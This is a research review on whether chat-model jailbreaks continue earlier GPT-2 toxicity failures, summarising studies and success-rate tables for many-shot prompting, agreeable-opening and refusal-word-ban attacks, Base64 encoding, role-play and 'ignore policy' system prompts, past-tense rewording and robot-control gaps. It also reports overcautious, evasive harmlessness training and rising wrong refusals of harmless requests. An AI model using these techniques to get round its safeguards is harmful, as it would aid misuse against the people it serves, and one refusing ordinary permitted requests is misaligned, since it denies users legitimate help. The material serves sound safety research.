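Vocabulary shifting ignores context by design, so it should lower the log-odds of toxic output by similar amounts after toxic and non-toxic openings. Further pretraining isn't designed to ignore context, but it also lowered the log-odds by almost the same amount after both kinds of opening. In the untreated model, a toxic opening raised the log-odds by about 1.2, which is more than further pretraining lowered them. Based on these figures, a constant penalty describes the best-known case of context override well.

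This pattern does not hold for every method. The same calculation on Welbl and colleagues' PPLM results gives a reduction of about 0.7 after non-toxic openings but only 0.4 after toxic ones, so the toxic context also weakened the treatment in that case. None of these methods was RLHF or taught a model to refuse. The table is therefore evidence that continuity explains detoxification well, but it does not show whether continuity also explains jailbreaks well.

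### How long a prompt does it take?

The best-known formal version of the continuity argument is by Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat a model's distribution over text as a mixture:

P = w · P₋ + (1 − w) · P₊

P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and w is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. The components can be thought of as different sources in the training data, some of them abusive. Each sentence has a behaviour score from −1 to +1, which could measure politeness, for example. Wolf and colleagues assume that the average score of P₋ is at or below some negative number γ after every possible prompt. They also assume that the components remain distinguishable, meaning that however much text has come before, the next sentence sampled from P₋ has a higher log-probability under P₋ than under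 P₊, on average by more than some fixed amount d.

Under these assumptions, each sentence sampled from P₋ is evidence that the whole text comes from the ill-behaved source. By Bayes' rule, it raises the log-odds of P₋ by more than d on average. The theorem is that there is a prompt of

(1/d) · [log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

sentences after which the model's average score is below γ + ε, where ε is as small a margin as one likes.

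The weight w appears only inside a logarithm, so making bad behaviour much rarer makes the required prompt only a little longer. With d = 5 and ε = 0.1, a prompt of 3.5 sentences is enough if the ill-behaved component has a weight of one in a million, and 6.3 sentences are enough if the weight is one in a trillion. These values are plausible. For the Llama models and the two behaviours they tested, Wolf and colleagues estimated d at 5 to 20 and log(1/w) at 18 to 30, which puts w below one in ten million.

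Further theorems cover common safeguards. If the developer puts a passage showing good behaviour before the user's text, the required prompt length grows in proportion to the length of that passage. If the software samples n answers and keeps the best-behaved one, the required length grows by only log(n)/d. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies count as evidence for P₊, so a user has to write more than in a single prompt.

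The main experiment used Llama 2 13B Chat, a model trained with RLHF. Nobody can extract a component like P₋ from a real model, so the researchers fine-tuned a copy to show the opposite of an agreeable personality, then gave the original model text that the copy had written. The original model began to respond in the same way after about three sentences, close to the length the researchers had estimated from the theory. The developer's default safety prompt delayed this by about one sentence.

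### Objections to the mixture

Any probability distribution can be split into two components, so that step assumes very little. The more demanding assumptions are that the bad component behaves badly after every prompt and that hostile text always counts as further evidence for it. The chat template gives a reason to doubt the second assumption. Even a well-behaved assistant will receive abuse from some users, so an abusive user message is weak evidence about how the assistant will reply. Abuse in the assistant's own earlier turns is much stronger evidence. If refusal training teaches a model to distinguish the two, d could be close to zero for anything a user writes, and the guaranteed prompt would be too long to use.

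Wolf and colleagues list other limits. Their proof builds its prompt by sampling from P₋, which an attacker does not have, although the fine-tuned copy was an adequate substitute. The guarantee also covers only the next sentence. One sentence is enough for a model to fail at being agreeable, but one sentence of a dangerous recipe is of little use, so a result about personality may not carry over to harmful instructions.

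*Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which concerns AI systems that advise on decisions, analyses how far a context must move a model, measured in KL divergence, to reverse its preference between two options. The distance rises steeply as the original preference approaches certainty, so strong training is in effect irreversible if context can move a model only a limited distance. In the worked example, raising the bad class from 0.7% to 50% takes a divergence of 1.8, and with a penalty of 10, reaching 50% takes 4.3. This is consistent with the theorem, because the distance grows roughly in step with the log-odds and the theorem lets every added sentence contribute more. Whether a limit on context protects a model depends on how much evidence a user can fit within it, and Wolf and colleagues agree that a cap on prompt length could work in theory.

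One of their findings also fits poorly with a constant penalty. When they ran the same experiment on the pretrained model, without RLHF, their estimate of d was only a fifth as large. They conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour. Each hostile sentence would then raise the log-odds of bad behaviour more in the chat model than in the pretrained model, so the gap between them would close as the prompt got longer. Context would both raise the reference probability and shrink the penalty. They present this as preliminary.

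### Counting examples in the prompt

Many-shot jailbreaking is a more direct test of whether the effects of context and training add together. The attacker fills the prompt with dozens or hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant misbehaves, and the target model tends to do the same. The number of exchanges measures how much evidence the context contains.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, fitted a curve to how behaviour changes as examples accumulate. Their equation separates a behaviour's prior, meaning its weight before any examples, from how well the model has already learned the behaviour and how quickly it learns from each example. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B on personality questionnaires and a set of harmful requests. The developer's own training had given the chat version a lower prior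 for the unsafe behaviours, but enough examples still brought its estimated weight on them close to the maximum, as continuity predicts.

The curve supports the prediction more firmly than it supports the interpretation of training as a change of prior. Arora and colleagues say that equations with no prior fitted the data about as well. They also trained small models on text from five artificial sources and then fine-tuned them to favour one. A little fine-tuning mostly changed the priors, but more of it also damaged the models' knowledge of the other sources. DPO changed the models' knowledge of the sources, including the favoured one, more than ordinary fine-tuning did, and it made every equation fit worse. Light training may therefore lower a prior and leave the rest of the model alone, but heavier training can also change what the model knows.

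Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested whether the effects of in-context examples and activation steering add together. They showed the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of an assistant answering in character, for example as a psychopathic or narcissistic person, then asked whether it would say statements typical of that character. At the same time they used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations to encourage or discourage the trait. In their equation, the log-odds of an in-character answer are the sum of a constant, a term proportional to the steering strength, and a term that grows with the number of examples. The equation's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98. It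 also predicted how many examples would make the trait more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97.

A small increase in context can therefore produce a sudden change in behaviour, as in the worked example, where the step from 90% to 99% took the trained model from 5.7% to 40%. But Bigelow and colleagues supplied the offset themselves by adding the same vector for every prompt. Their result is good evidence that context adds to a fixed offset in log-odds, but it does not establish the disputed point, that refusal training creates such an offset.

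### Is "never zero" enough?

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, describe most alignment training as support-preserving, meaning that the trained model can still produce whatever the base model could, but at a lower probability. They argue that a filter with limited computing power cannot catch every harmful output that remains. When they put several kinds of filter around current models, the measured rate of harmful outputs fell as the filters did more work, then levelled off above zero.

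A probability above zero is not enough to support the continuity argument on its own, because softmax gives every token a positive probability whatever the training, even in a model that had never read anything dangerous. The argument depends on whether somebody could write a context that raises the probability to a useful level. The measured floor is also hard to interpret, because Dutt and colleagues identified harmful outputs largely by keywords. False alarms from a keyword list could alone keep the rate above zero, much as classifier errors dominated the last few percent in the strongest detoxification results of Welbl and colleagues. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, still lists as an open problem whether anyone can guarantee mathematically that a model will not behave harmfully.

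### Who connects the two periods

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) explicitly link early detoxification failures to later jailbreaks. They write that researchers have found alignment surprisingly easy to undo, citing the 2019 triggers of Wallace and colleagues and three papers from 2023, including the one by Wei and colleagues on jailbreaks. In their own experiments, DPO made GPT-2 less toxic without removing its ability to write toxic text, and they offer this as an explanation of why jailbreaks are possible. Wolf and colleagues make a similar connection, listing the 2019 triggers a few sentences before the ChatGPT jailbreaks that ask the model to play a malicious character.

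The 2019 triggers are a poor precedent for undoing alignment because the GPT-2 that Wallace and colleagues attacked had not been aligned. The return of toxicity after further pretraining is a better precedent from that period.

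## The case for a break: refusal is a decision about a request

Openly hostile prompts made GPT-2 more abusive, with or without detoxification. Refusal-trained chat models, by contrast, tend to be more likely to decline a request the more plainly it states its harmful purpose. In 2023, GPT-4 answered only one of 32 undisguised harmful requests, and attackers succeeded far more often when they disguised them.

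The case for a break starts from this reversal. If refusal depends on sorting requests, a jailbreak works when the model sorts a request wrongly, or when something else it has learned outweighs the result. Neither requires giving the model hostile text to continue. The reversal applies to what a user asks for but not to everything a prompt can contain, since many-shot prompts full of misbehaving assistants make chat models misbehave.

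### Teaching a chatbot to change the subject

This problem arose early with chatbots, because they have to reply to whoever is talking to them. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, paid crowdworkers to provoke BlenderBot and several other bots into saying something offensive. (This is not the Xu group that detoxified GPT-2.) Each conversation ran for 14 turns, and the worker marked each of the bot's replies as safe or unsafe. This produced 5,784 conversations with 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages were offensive, and the bots wrote a third of those.

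At first many workers swore at the bot, which existing classifiers could detect. New instructions suggested asking open questions about sensitive subjects. The workers then wrote fewer offensive messages and got more offensive replies.

The researchers trained a classifier on these conversations and used it to check both the user's message and the bot's draft reply. If it flagged either, the bot proposed a new topic, picked at random from 1,087 harmless ones. For example, when one user said he went to the park to take people's things, the bot invited him to talk about Cheetos. Raters then judged replies to 180 provocative conversations that the researchers had kept out of training.

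| System | Replies judged acceptable |
|---|---|
| BlenderBot alone | 55.0% |
| BlenderBot trained to change the subject itself | 75.6% |
| BlenderBot with a classifier trained on older data | 87.2% |
| BlenderBot with a classifier trained on the provoked conversations | 94.4% |
| The same, plus a filter for sensitive topics | 96.6% |

The 75.6% system is the closest precursor to refusal training. When a classifier flagged a training conversation, Xu and colleagues replaced the original reply with a change of subject, then fine-tuned BlenderBot on the result. The finished bot needed no classifier because it had learned to respond to such messages by changing the subject. Deleting those conversations, as a detoxifier would, might have left the bot unable to answer abuse except by copying it.

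The classifier was still for detecting offensiveness, though. Users' offensive messages drew offensive replies about a third of the time, roughly two and a half times as often as inoffensive messages did, so these bots as a group still followed the GPT-2 pattern. Even the bot with the best classifier engaged with a question about whether it would kill someone if nobody could see. The researchers needed a second classifier for subjects such as drugs and medical advice, where a polite answer can do harm. Their ordinary safety classifier flagged less than 10% of messages in a test set on sensitive topics.

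### What harmlessness training rewarded

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Anthropic, 2021) covers both kinds of harm in a single definition. Under this definition, a harmless AI is not offensive or discriminatory, and it politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb. Ideally, it also recognises disguised attempts to get that help.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) turned this aim into training data in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers talked to a 52-billion-parameter model and saw two replies at every turn. In the helpfulness task, they asked for ordinary assistance and picked the more helpful reply. In the red-teaming task, they deliberately tried to make the model misbehave, for example by helping with a bank robbery or using toxic language. They picked the *more harmful*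 reply, and the conversation continued from it. The first round of collection gave 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming ones.

A preference model (the reward model in RLHF) learned to score the more helpful reply higher in the first set and the less harmful reply higher in the second. The workers used their own ideas of helpful and harmful, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their choices only about 63% of the time.

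Some of the resulting models were overcautious and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues explain that a flat "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good score on a red-teaming prompt, and that learning to give it "just requires learning to classify harmful requests". Being helpful is harder to learn, so training overshot on harmlessness while helpfulness lagged. Data collection added to the problem because each conversation continued from the worse reply, which left few examples of how to handle a harmful conversation well after the first turn. The researchers had hoped for a model that would explain what was wrong with a request and perhaps talk the user out of it.

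A later Anthropic paper, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), attributes evasiveness more directly to the reward. It reports that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers, and that a model asked one objectionable question could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. In the new method, a model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to written principles, and an AI then ranked answers for harmlessness. The aim was a model that still declined but explained why. A footnote acknowledges that evasiveness could be a virtue in some settings and cites the 2020 chatbot work.

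### Harm without bad language, and a duty to obey

The workers compared replies, and nobody labelled the intent behind a request. But which reply is better depends on the request, so the preference model had to take the request into account. Bai and colleagues conjecture that the model may first identify the kind of conversation and then score the reply accordingly. They did show that the information needed to do this was available. After seeing ten harmful prompts, a simple detector that used only the model's internal activations ranked a harmful prompt above an ordinary one about 94% of the time. The detector may have relied partly on writing style, since red-teamers may write differently from people who want help with an email.

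The definition of harm also changed, from how a text is worded to what it helps somebody do. *SIGMA* (2026) uses a written specification that requires the model to weigh the likelihood that a request will lead to harm, the harm's severity and reversibility, the number of people affected and how directly the model would have caused it. The specification also forbids withholding freely available information because of its topic alone.

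Finally, the chat model has been trained to comply with requests, which can conflict with being harmless. A preference model trained only on helpfulness data did significantly worse than chance at picking the less harmful reply, and one trained only on harmlessness data did equally badly at picking the more helpful one. A good plan for a bank robbery, for example, is helpful to the person who asks for it but harmful. Training on both kinds of data largely solved the problem, and larger models handled the mixture better. Detoxification could make GPT-2 somewhat less fluent, but it didn't create this conflict, because no one had trained GPT-2 to do what a prompt asked.

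### Is a refusal just another continuation?

A defender of continuity can reply that a refusal is text like any other. In the training data an apology follows each harmful request, so the model has learned that apologies come next. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) offers some support. In one experiment, models were trained to produce either a fixed refusal or a fixed, fluent sentence unrelated to the request. They learned either one within roughly 100 training steps and reproduced it almost perfectly after new harmful prompts. The paper concludes that fixed refusals behave like a target that doesn't depend on the input.

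That is good evidence that the words of a refusal are easy to learn, but much weaker evidence about when a model will use them, because those prompts were all harmful and a model could succeed by always giving the same reply. The label "continuation" doesn't help either, since the correct answer to a sum is also a continuation.

The two sides disagree about what the probability of refusing depends on. If it depends on how harmful the request is, the model should still refuse when a harmful request is reworded, and should comply when a small change in wording removes the harm. A model that has only learned which phrases come before an apology would get both cases wrong.

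### Two ways to break a refusal

Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for jailbreaks and tested them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. One explanation, *competing objectives*, is that a prompt can set a model's safety training against its other training. One attack asks the model to begin its answer with a cheerful, agreeable phrase. The instruction looks harmless, and training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions. After such a phrase, a refusal is very unlikely in pretraining text. Another attack forbids the words that refusals normally use.

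The other explanation, *mismatched generalization*, is that safety training has shallow coverage. The researchers' main example is Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. Large models learn to read Base64 by training on web text, but the safety training data probably contains few requests written in it.

They tried 30 methods, including sending the request unchanged, on 32 requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests, and labelled the answers by hand. The table gives the share of requests that got an on-topic answer.

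| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Request unchanged | 3% | 0% |
| Agreeable opening | 22% | 0% |
| Neutral greeting as the opening | 6% | 0% |
| Ban on the words of refusal | 25% | 16% |
| Request and answer both in Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| Best role-play prompt from a public website | 75% | 0% |
| Strongest combination of techniques on GPT-4 | 94% | 81% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

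With only 32 requests, a single answer changes a result by about three percentage points, so the small differences mean little. The large ones held up when Wei and colleagues ran the three best attacks on 317 new requests that both GPT-4 and Claude had refused. At least one attack worked on 96% of them for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude.

The controls fit the competing-objectives explanation. A neutral greeting worked much less well than an agreeable phrase, and reversing the rules about forbidden words to encourage apologies reduced the success rate to zero. The source of an instruction also mattered. A prompt casting the model as an evil confidant never worked on GPT-4 as a user's message, but GPT-4 answered 53% of the requests when the prompt was placed in the system prompt, where a developer sets the model's instructions. GPT-2 reads all its input as one undivided stretch of text, with no separate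 place for a developer's instructions.

Claude refused all requests made with the public website's role-play prompts, except for a few under one prompt. Wei and colleagues believe Anthropic had trained it against harmful role play. Claude also refused a harmless request presented as role play, so the training apparently taught it to respond to the format rather than judge the request. Other attacks still worked.

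GPT-3.5 Turbo was safe from Base64 mostly because it couldn't read the encoded requests, and 91% of its answers to them were unclear. More capable models can understand more ways of disguising a request, so Wei and colleagues argue that safety training has to keep pace with a model's other abilities.

One result favours continuity. Encoding only the request worked on 9% of requests to GPT-4 and encoding only the answer worked on 6%, compared with 34% for encoding both. If refusal depended only on a judgement of the request, encoding the answer as well shouldn't have added much. Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that what the model has already written of its answer affects whether it refuses.

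### Could a detoxified GPT-2 fail in these ways?

Competing objectives have no clear counterpart in GPT-2, which would have treated a request to begin with a friendly phrase as text to continue. The second half of Wei and colleagues' explanation does apply, because an agreeable opening makes a harmful answer likely in much the same way as an unfinished stock phrase made abuse likely. An attacker using GPT-2 could write that opening himself, but a user confined to a chat window has to get the model to write it, which depends on the model obeying the request.

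Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training objective, including the KL penalty used for InstructGPT. That penalty can hardly have mattered in Anthropic's early work, where Bai and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.001 and thought it might be unnecessary. The optimum for KL-penalised training divides the reward gap between replies by this weight. A gap of 1 on their scale, which means people prefer the better reply about 73% of the time, would therefore lower the log-odds of the worse kind of reply by 1,000. If training had reached that optimum, it is hard to imagine a prompt that could make up the difference. A jailbreak of such a model must mean that training stopped well short of the optimum, or that what the model learned from the reward failed to apply to the prompt. The first explanation would suit the continuity argument, and the second is close to what its opponents believe.

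Mismatched generalization does have a clear counterpart in the 2020 chatbot experiments, where fine-tuning BlenderBot on friendly conversation improved its replies only in the kind of conversation the training covered. In ordinary chat, the share of replies that a classifier flagged fell from 8.1% to 1.8%. When people tried to provoke it, the fine-tuned bot gave acceptable replies 55.0% of the time, compared with 57.2% without the fine-tuning.

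The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear. The clean documents used for further pretraining can't have included many hostile passages, yet the training worked almost as well on toxic openings as on others. PPLM is a better match, because its effect weakened on toxic openings. Almost every trained system does worse on inputs unlike its training data, so finding this weakness in both periods is little evidence for a more specific common cause, though it is a reason to test widely.

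### A change of tense

A simple change of tense showed how uneven the coverage of refusal training was. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did such things in the past, with up to 20 attempts per request. The attack success rate, the share of requests for which at least one attempt got a harmful answer, rose from 1% to 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

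Part of that rise comes from repeated attempts, but a single attempt reached 57%. The 88% also depends on using GPT-4 as the judge. With two other automatic judges, it was 65% and 73%. The success rate rose from 0% to 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0% to 27% on Llama-3 8B. Rewriting the requests in the future tense worked less well on every model, although its success rate on GPT-4o was still 61%.

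A model that judges harm could still answer a dangerous question about the past by mistake, because such questions often do come from people interested in history. These answers still look like evidence against the idea that models judge harm, since the information in them could be just as dangerous. The early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview, which write out their reasoning before they answer, made this kind of mistake. Summaries of their reasoning included the possibility that a request was harmful, but the models then often answered because it referred to the past. The attack's success rates were 84% on o1-mini and 78% on o1-preview, though many of the answers were too general to be much use to an attacker. A model that considers the danger and then excuses it has made a poor decision about a request, and it is hard to find anything similar in GPT-2.

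The attack was weakest for harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think this is probably because those requests contain more conspicuous words. If so, models detected harm best in requests that a word filter might also have caught, and refusal in 2024 still relied partly on vocabulary.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense requests, each answered with a refusal, mixed with ordinary conversations. When refusals made up 5% of the mixture, the attack's success rate on requests about other subjects fell from 74% to 0%, but refusals of harmless requests about similar topics rose from 3% to 22%. With refusals at 2% of the mixture, the attack still worked 24% of the time, and harmless requests were refused 6% of the time. The researchers note that refusal training in English carries over quite well to other languages. They suspect, but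 did not test, that models represent a sentence and its translation more similarly than the same sentence in two tenses.

### Robots, combinations and lookalike requests

More capable models still have this problem. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, tasks such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of these requests when a user asked for written instructions. When they controlled a simulated robot themselves, they refused between 18% and 25%, depending on how they controlled it. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every written request but did not refuse in any of its trials on a physical robot.

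Models often misidentified objects in the camera image, which caused some of these failures. To rule out this cause, Sun and colleagues also gave the models a list of the objects. When asked in text for a plan, with the same list, the models refused to put a lithium power bank in water in 68 of 70 samples, but they never refused when controlling the simulated robot. In the 174 physical-robot runs where models complied with the burner instruction, they never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models brought up these hazards in text.

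The prompts contained no abuse to imitate and little or no adversarial pressure, so hostile context can't explain the drop. The models mostly seem not to have assessed the hazard once the request came as a job for a robot. A defender of continuity could still argue that after a long series of robot commands, another command is most likely to come next, and Sun and colleagues did not run base models to check. The study also has only five tasks, each with a single wording, and an AI model labelled the simulated trials.

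Combining known attacks can defeat defences that hold against each attack alone, much as Wei and colleagues found in 2023. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, a single technique succeeded in one of seven categories of harm on an open OpenAI model, and a combination succeeded in five. The study is small. Its explanation is that reinforcement learning only changes how often a model uses abilities it already has, which fits the case for continuity between early detoxification failures and later jailbreaks.

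All these cases change the form of a request and leave the harm in place. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) covers the opposite case, in which a request looks harmful but isn't. Training a model only to refuse harmful political prompts lowered its rate of unsafe behaviour on broader safety tests from 26% to 0.1%. It also raised the model's refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, from 2% to 74%. The model had become more likely to refuse in general, and the paper acknowledges that the gain in safety can't be separated from the rise in wrong refusals.

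Including pairs of similar prompts, one harmful and one harmless, in the training data worked much better. On a new set of pairs, wrong refusals of the harmless prompts fell from 33% to 4%, while correct refusals of the harmful ones fell from 92% to 88%. A general reluctance to answer can't produce that result, because the model has to tell the two prompts in a pair apart. So refusal can be a decision about the request, at least for requests close to the training examples, but refusal training doesn't guarantee that it will be.

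## Old toxicity tests and old attacks tried on chat models

If hostile openings affect chat models as they affected GPT-2, the chat models' toxicity scores should be lower than GPT-2's but still rise as the openings get more hostile. If refusal depends on recognising harm, these models should decline to continue the most hostile openings. Since 2022, researchers have given the RealToxicityPrompts openings to models trained with human feedback, so we can check both predictions against their results.

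The test gave GPT-2 only half a sentence, whereas a chat model usually receives the half-sentence in a user's turn with an instruction to continue it. Refusals also count as non-toxic, so a low toxicity score can mean either that the model wrote something mild or that it refused.

### InstructGPT and the effect of obedience

Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 and InstructGPT 5,000 of the openings, roughly half of them mild and half hostile. Each model continued them with no instruction, then with an instruction to be polite and respectful, and then with one to be as biased and offensive as possible. The table gives average toxicity scores for the largest models.

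| Instruction | GPT-3 | GPT-3 trained on written demonstrations only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

GPT-3's scores span 0.054 and InstructGPT's span 0.204, almost four times as much. GPT-3 processes an instruction as one more line of text, and in web text a request for politeness is a poor predictor of the sentence that follows. RLHF rewarded InstructGPT for following instructions, so its output came to depend more on them, whether they called for courtesy or abuse.

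People who rated continuations of 1,729 openings agreed that InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when the models were told to be respectful, and about as toxic without an instruction. They rated the model trained only on demonstrations the least toxic. They also liked its text least and thought it fit the openings worst, so some of its low toxicity may come from very short or broken answers.

Only one of InstructGPT's three toxicity scores fell, probably because the training didn't penalise toxicity that a user had asked for. A constant penalty on toxic text would have lowered all three. Ouyang and colleagues deliberately let the model carry out harmful requests. In an example they picked, a user asked how to steal from a grocery shop. GPT-3 wrote more questions of a similar kind, while InstructGPT gave advice.

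The InstructGPT results therefore don't establish how refusal works, but they show a kind of context override that was largely absent from GPT-2. When told to be offensive, InstructGPT wrote very toxic text even after mild openings, so an attacker no longer had to supply abusive text for the model to continue.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same openings

A year later, *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which did refuse some requests. The test used 1,200 non-toxic openings and 1,200 that the dataset marks as "challenging" because they are especially likely to draw out toxic text. As in 2020, each model wrote 25 continuations per opening, but these could run to 150 tokens, up from 20. The table gives toxicity probabilities.

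| Model and instructions | Non-toxic openings | Challenging openings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, no instructions | 31% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5, neutral instructions | 1.2% | 32% |
| GPT-4, neutral instructions | 0.3% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, adversarial instructions | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-4, adversarial instructions | 100% | 100% |

The expected maximum toxicity with neutral instructions and non-toxic openings was 0.13 for GPT-3.5 and 0.11 for GPT-4, down from 0.43 for GPT-3. No detoxification method tested on GPT-2 in 2020 brought the probability of toxicity down to nearly 1%, even with much shorter continuations.

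Hostile openings still had a large effect. If all openings of one kind carry the same risk, GPT-4's two figures under neutral instructions correspond to toxic text in about 1.5% of individual continuations after hostile openings and 0.012% after the others, more than a hundredfold difference. Training had made toxic text rare, but hostile context brought some of it back, as continuity predicts.

The adversarial instructions, given in both the system prompt and the user's turn, told the model that it need not follow OpenAI's policy or human morals, and that toxic and rude language was preferable. With them, the expected maximum toxicity after non-toxic openings rose to 0.76 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, well above GPT-3's score. Wang and colleagues did not give GPT-3 the same instructions, so the comparison is uneven. They suspect that GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 because it follows instructions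 more precisely, which matches the pattern in InstructGPT.

They also wrote 33 system prompts to draw out toxic text. Some told the model to play a nasty character, some disguised the task as a game or a computer program, and others simply asked for offensive language. The plain instructions worked best on average, and the three most effective prompts all told the model to swear. Wei and colleagues found the opposite with dangerous requests, where disguises worked far better than asking plainly.

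GPT-4's safeguards against offensive language and against dangerous help evidently differed in strength, as they do in OpenAI's later rules. A toxicity probability of 100% under these instructions therefore mostly measures how readily GPT-4 would be rude on request, and is poor evidence of how easily someone could get it to explain how to make a weapon.

### When nastier openings produced less abuse

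Wang and colleagues then tried to make the benchmark harder. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 continue the challenging openings, cut the resulting sentences in half, and kept the 1,200 most toxic second halves from each model as new openings. These were more toxic on average than the original openings. The table gives the toxicity probabilities under neutral instructions, with GPT-3 for comparison.

| Source of the openings | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
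|---|---|---|---|
| Challenging openings from the web | 100% | 32% | 31% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 100% | 7% | 17% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 100% | 13% | 19% |

GPT-3 was already at the ceiling, but its expected maximum toxicity still rose from 0.84 to 0.87 and 0.90. The chat models produced less abuse after the more hostile prompts. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the models refused more often because the hostility was easier to detect.

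This result from a detoxification benchmark is what we would expect if there were a break between early detoxification failures and later jailbreaks, but it has weaknesses. The researchers conjecture that the refusal rate was higher but don't count refusals. The new openings also differ from the old ones in style as well as hostility. GPT-4's openings were more toxic than GPT-3.5's but drew slightly more abuse, so a more toxic opening did not always lead to a safer answer.

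The results suggest that both accounts are partly right. The chat models' toxicity rose as openings went from harmless to hostile, as GPT-2's had. It then fell as the openings became even more blatantly hostile, probably because the models started refusing.

### Personas, and prompts that stopped working

Giving a chat model a character also changes its context without adding any abusive text. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT 90 characters through the system prompt and had each continue 2,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts. The average toxicity score was 0.09 both with no character and as "a good person", but 0.42 as "a bad person" and 0.53 as "a nasty person". Famous people made much less difference, with dictators averaging 0.16 and business people 0.11.

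The researchers also asked ChatGPT to say something bad about various countries, religions and other subjects. It answered 13% of the time with no character and 96% of the time as "a bad person". The requests were no less harmful with the character, so a model that refused based only on harm should have kept refusing. Continuity easily explains the result, because a nasty speaker is likely to say nasty things. So do competing objectives, because the model was also instructed to stay in character.

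In *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023) found that giving the model a character to play affected toxicity less than Deshpande and colleagues had reported, and that the content of the prompt mattered more. Some deliberately toxic prompts from earlier studies no longer produced harmful replies. This did not mean that the models had become resistant to instructions of that kind, because Wang and colleagues' own adversarial instructions worked almost every time on the same March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

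Zhang, Shen and colleagues also argue that RealToxicityPrompts is a poor guide to how people use a chat model, because users give it instructions and seldom ask it to finish half a sentence. Among 52,002 more typical prompts and replies, only 13 had a toxicity score above 0.5. They based 20 requests for witty insults on one of these 13, and ChatGPT's replies scored 0.478 on average. ChatGPT refused when they named an identifiable group as the target.

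A general reluctance to write rude text can't explain the difference, because an insult is rude whether or not it has a target. ChatGPT seems to have distinguished jokes from attacks on a group, although it may have relied on little more than the group's name.

Later work also suggests that tone and refusal have separate influences. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) gave four models characters described in positive, neutral or negative terms. The descriptions shifted toxicity in fairly consistent directions across the models, but they made some models refuse less and DeepSeek refuse more. *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity* (2025), whose tests include RealToxicityPrompts, similarly found that changing traits such as agreeableness could raise or lower toxicity. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if tone follows context much as it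 did in GPT-2, while refusal depends on how each developer trained the model.

### The newest measurements

The most recent results come from open models far smaller than the leading ones of 2026. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,200 challenging openings to models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, under system prompts that were neutral, encouraged toxicity or forbade it. The table shows the share of individual responses that scored as toxic, a more lenient measure than the worst of 25 responses.

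| Model | Neutral | Toxicity encouraged | Toxicity forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 21% | 67% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3.2% | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 7.3% | 28% | 6.6% |
| s1.1-1.5B | 39% | 45% | 40% |

Instructions greatly raised or lowered the toxicity of Qwen's 14-billion-parameter model, as they did with InstructGPT. The last two rows show the reverse process, in which further training on worked examples of reasoning made the small Qwen model much more toxic. Instructions hardly affected the toxicity of the resulting model, s1.1-1.5B, even when they forbade it.

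Adversarial instructions do not always bring toxic text back. Six adversarial system prompts, including role play and direct orders to swear, left the average toxicity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct almost unchanged. In a closely related test, Kini and colleagues asked the same model to agree or disagree with stereotyped statements. When the system prompt told it that it hated the group in question, the share of responses that an AI judge labelled discriminatory rose from 0% to 79%. The model's training had apparently covered swearing much better than prejudice.

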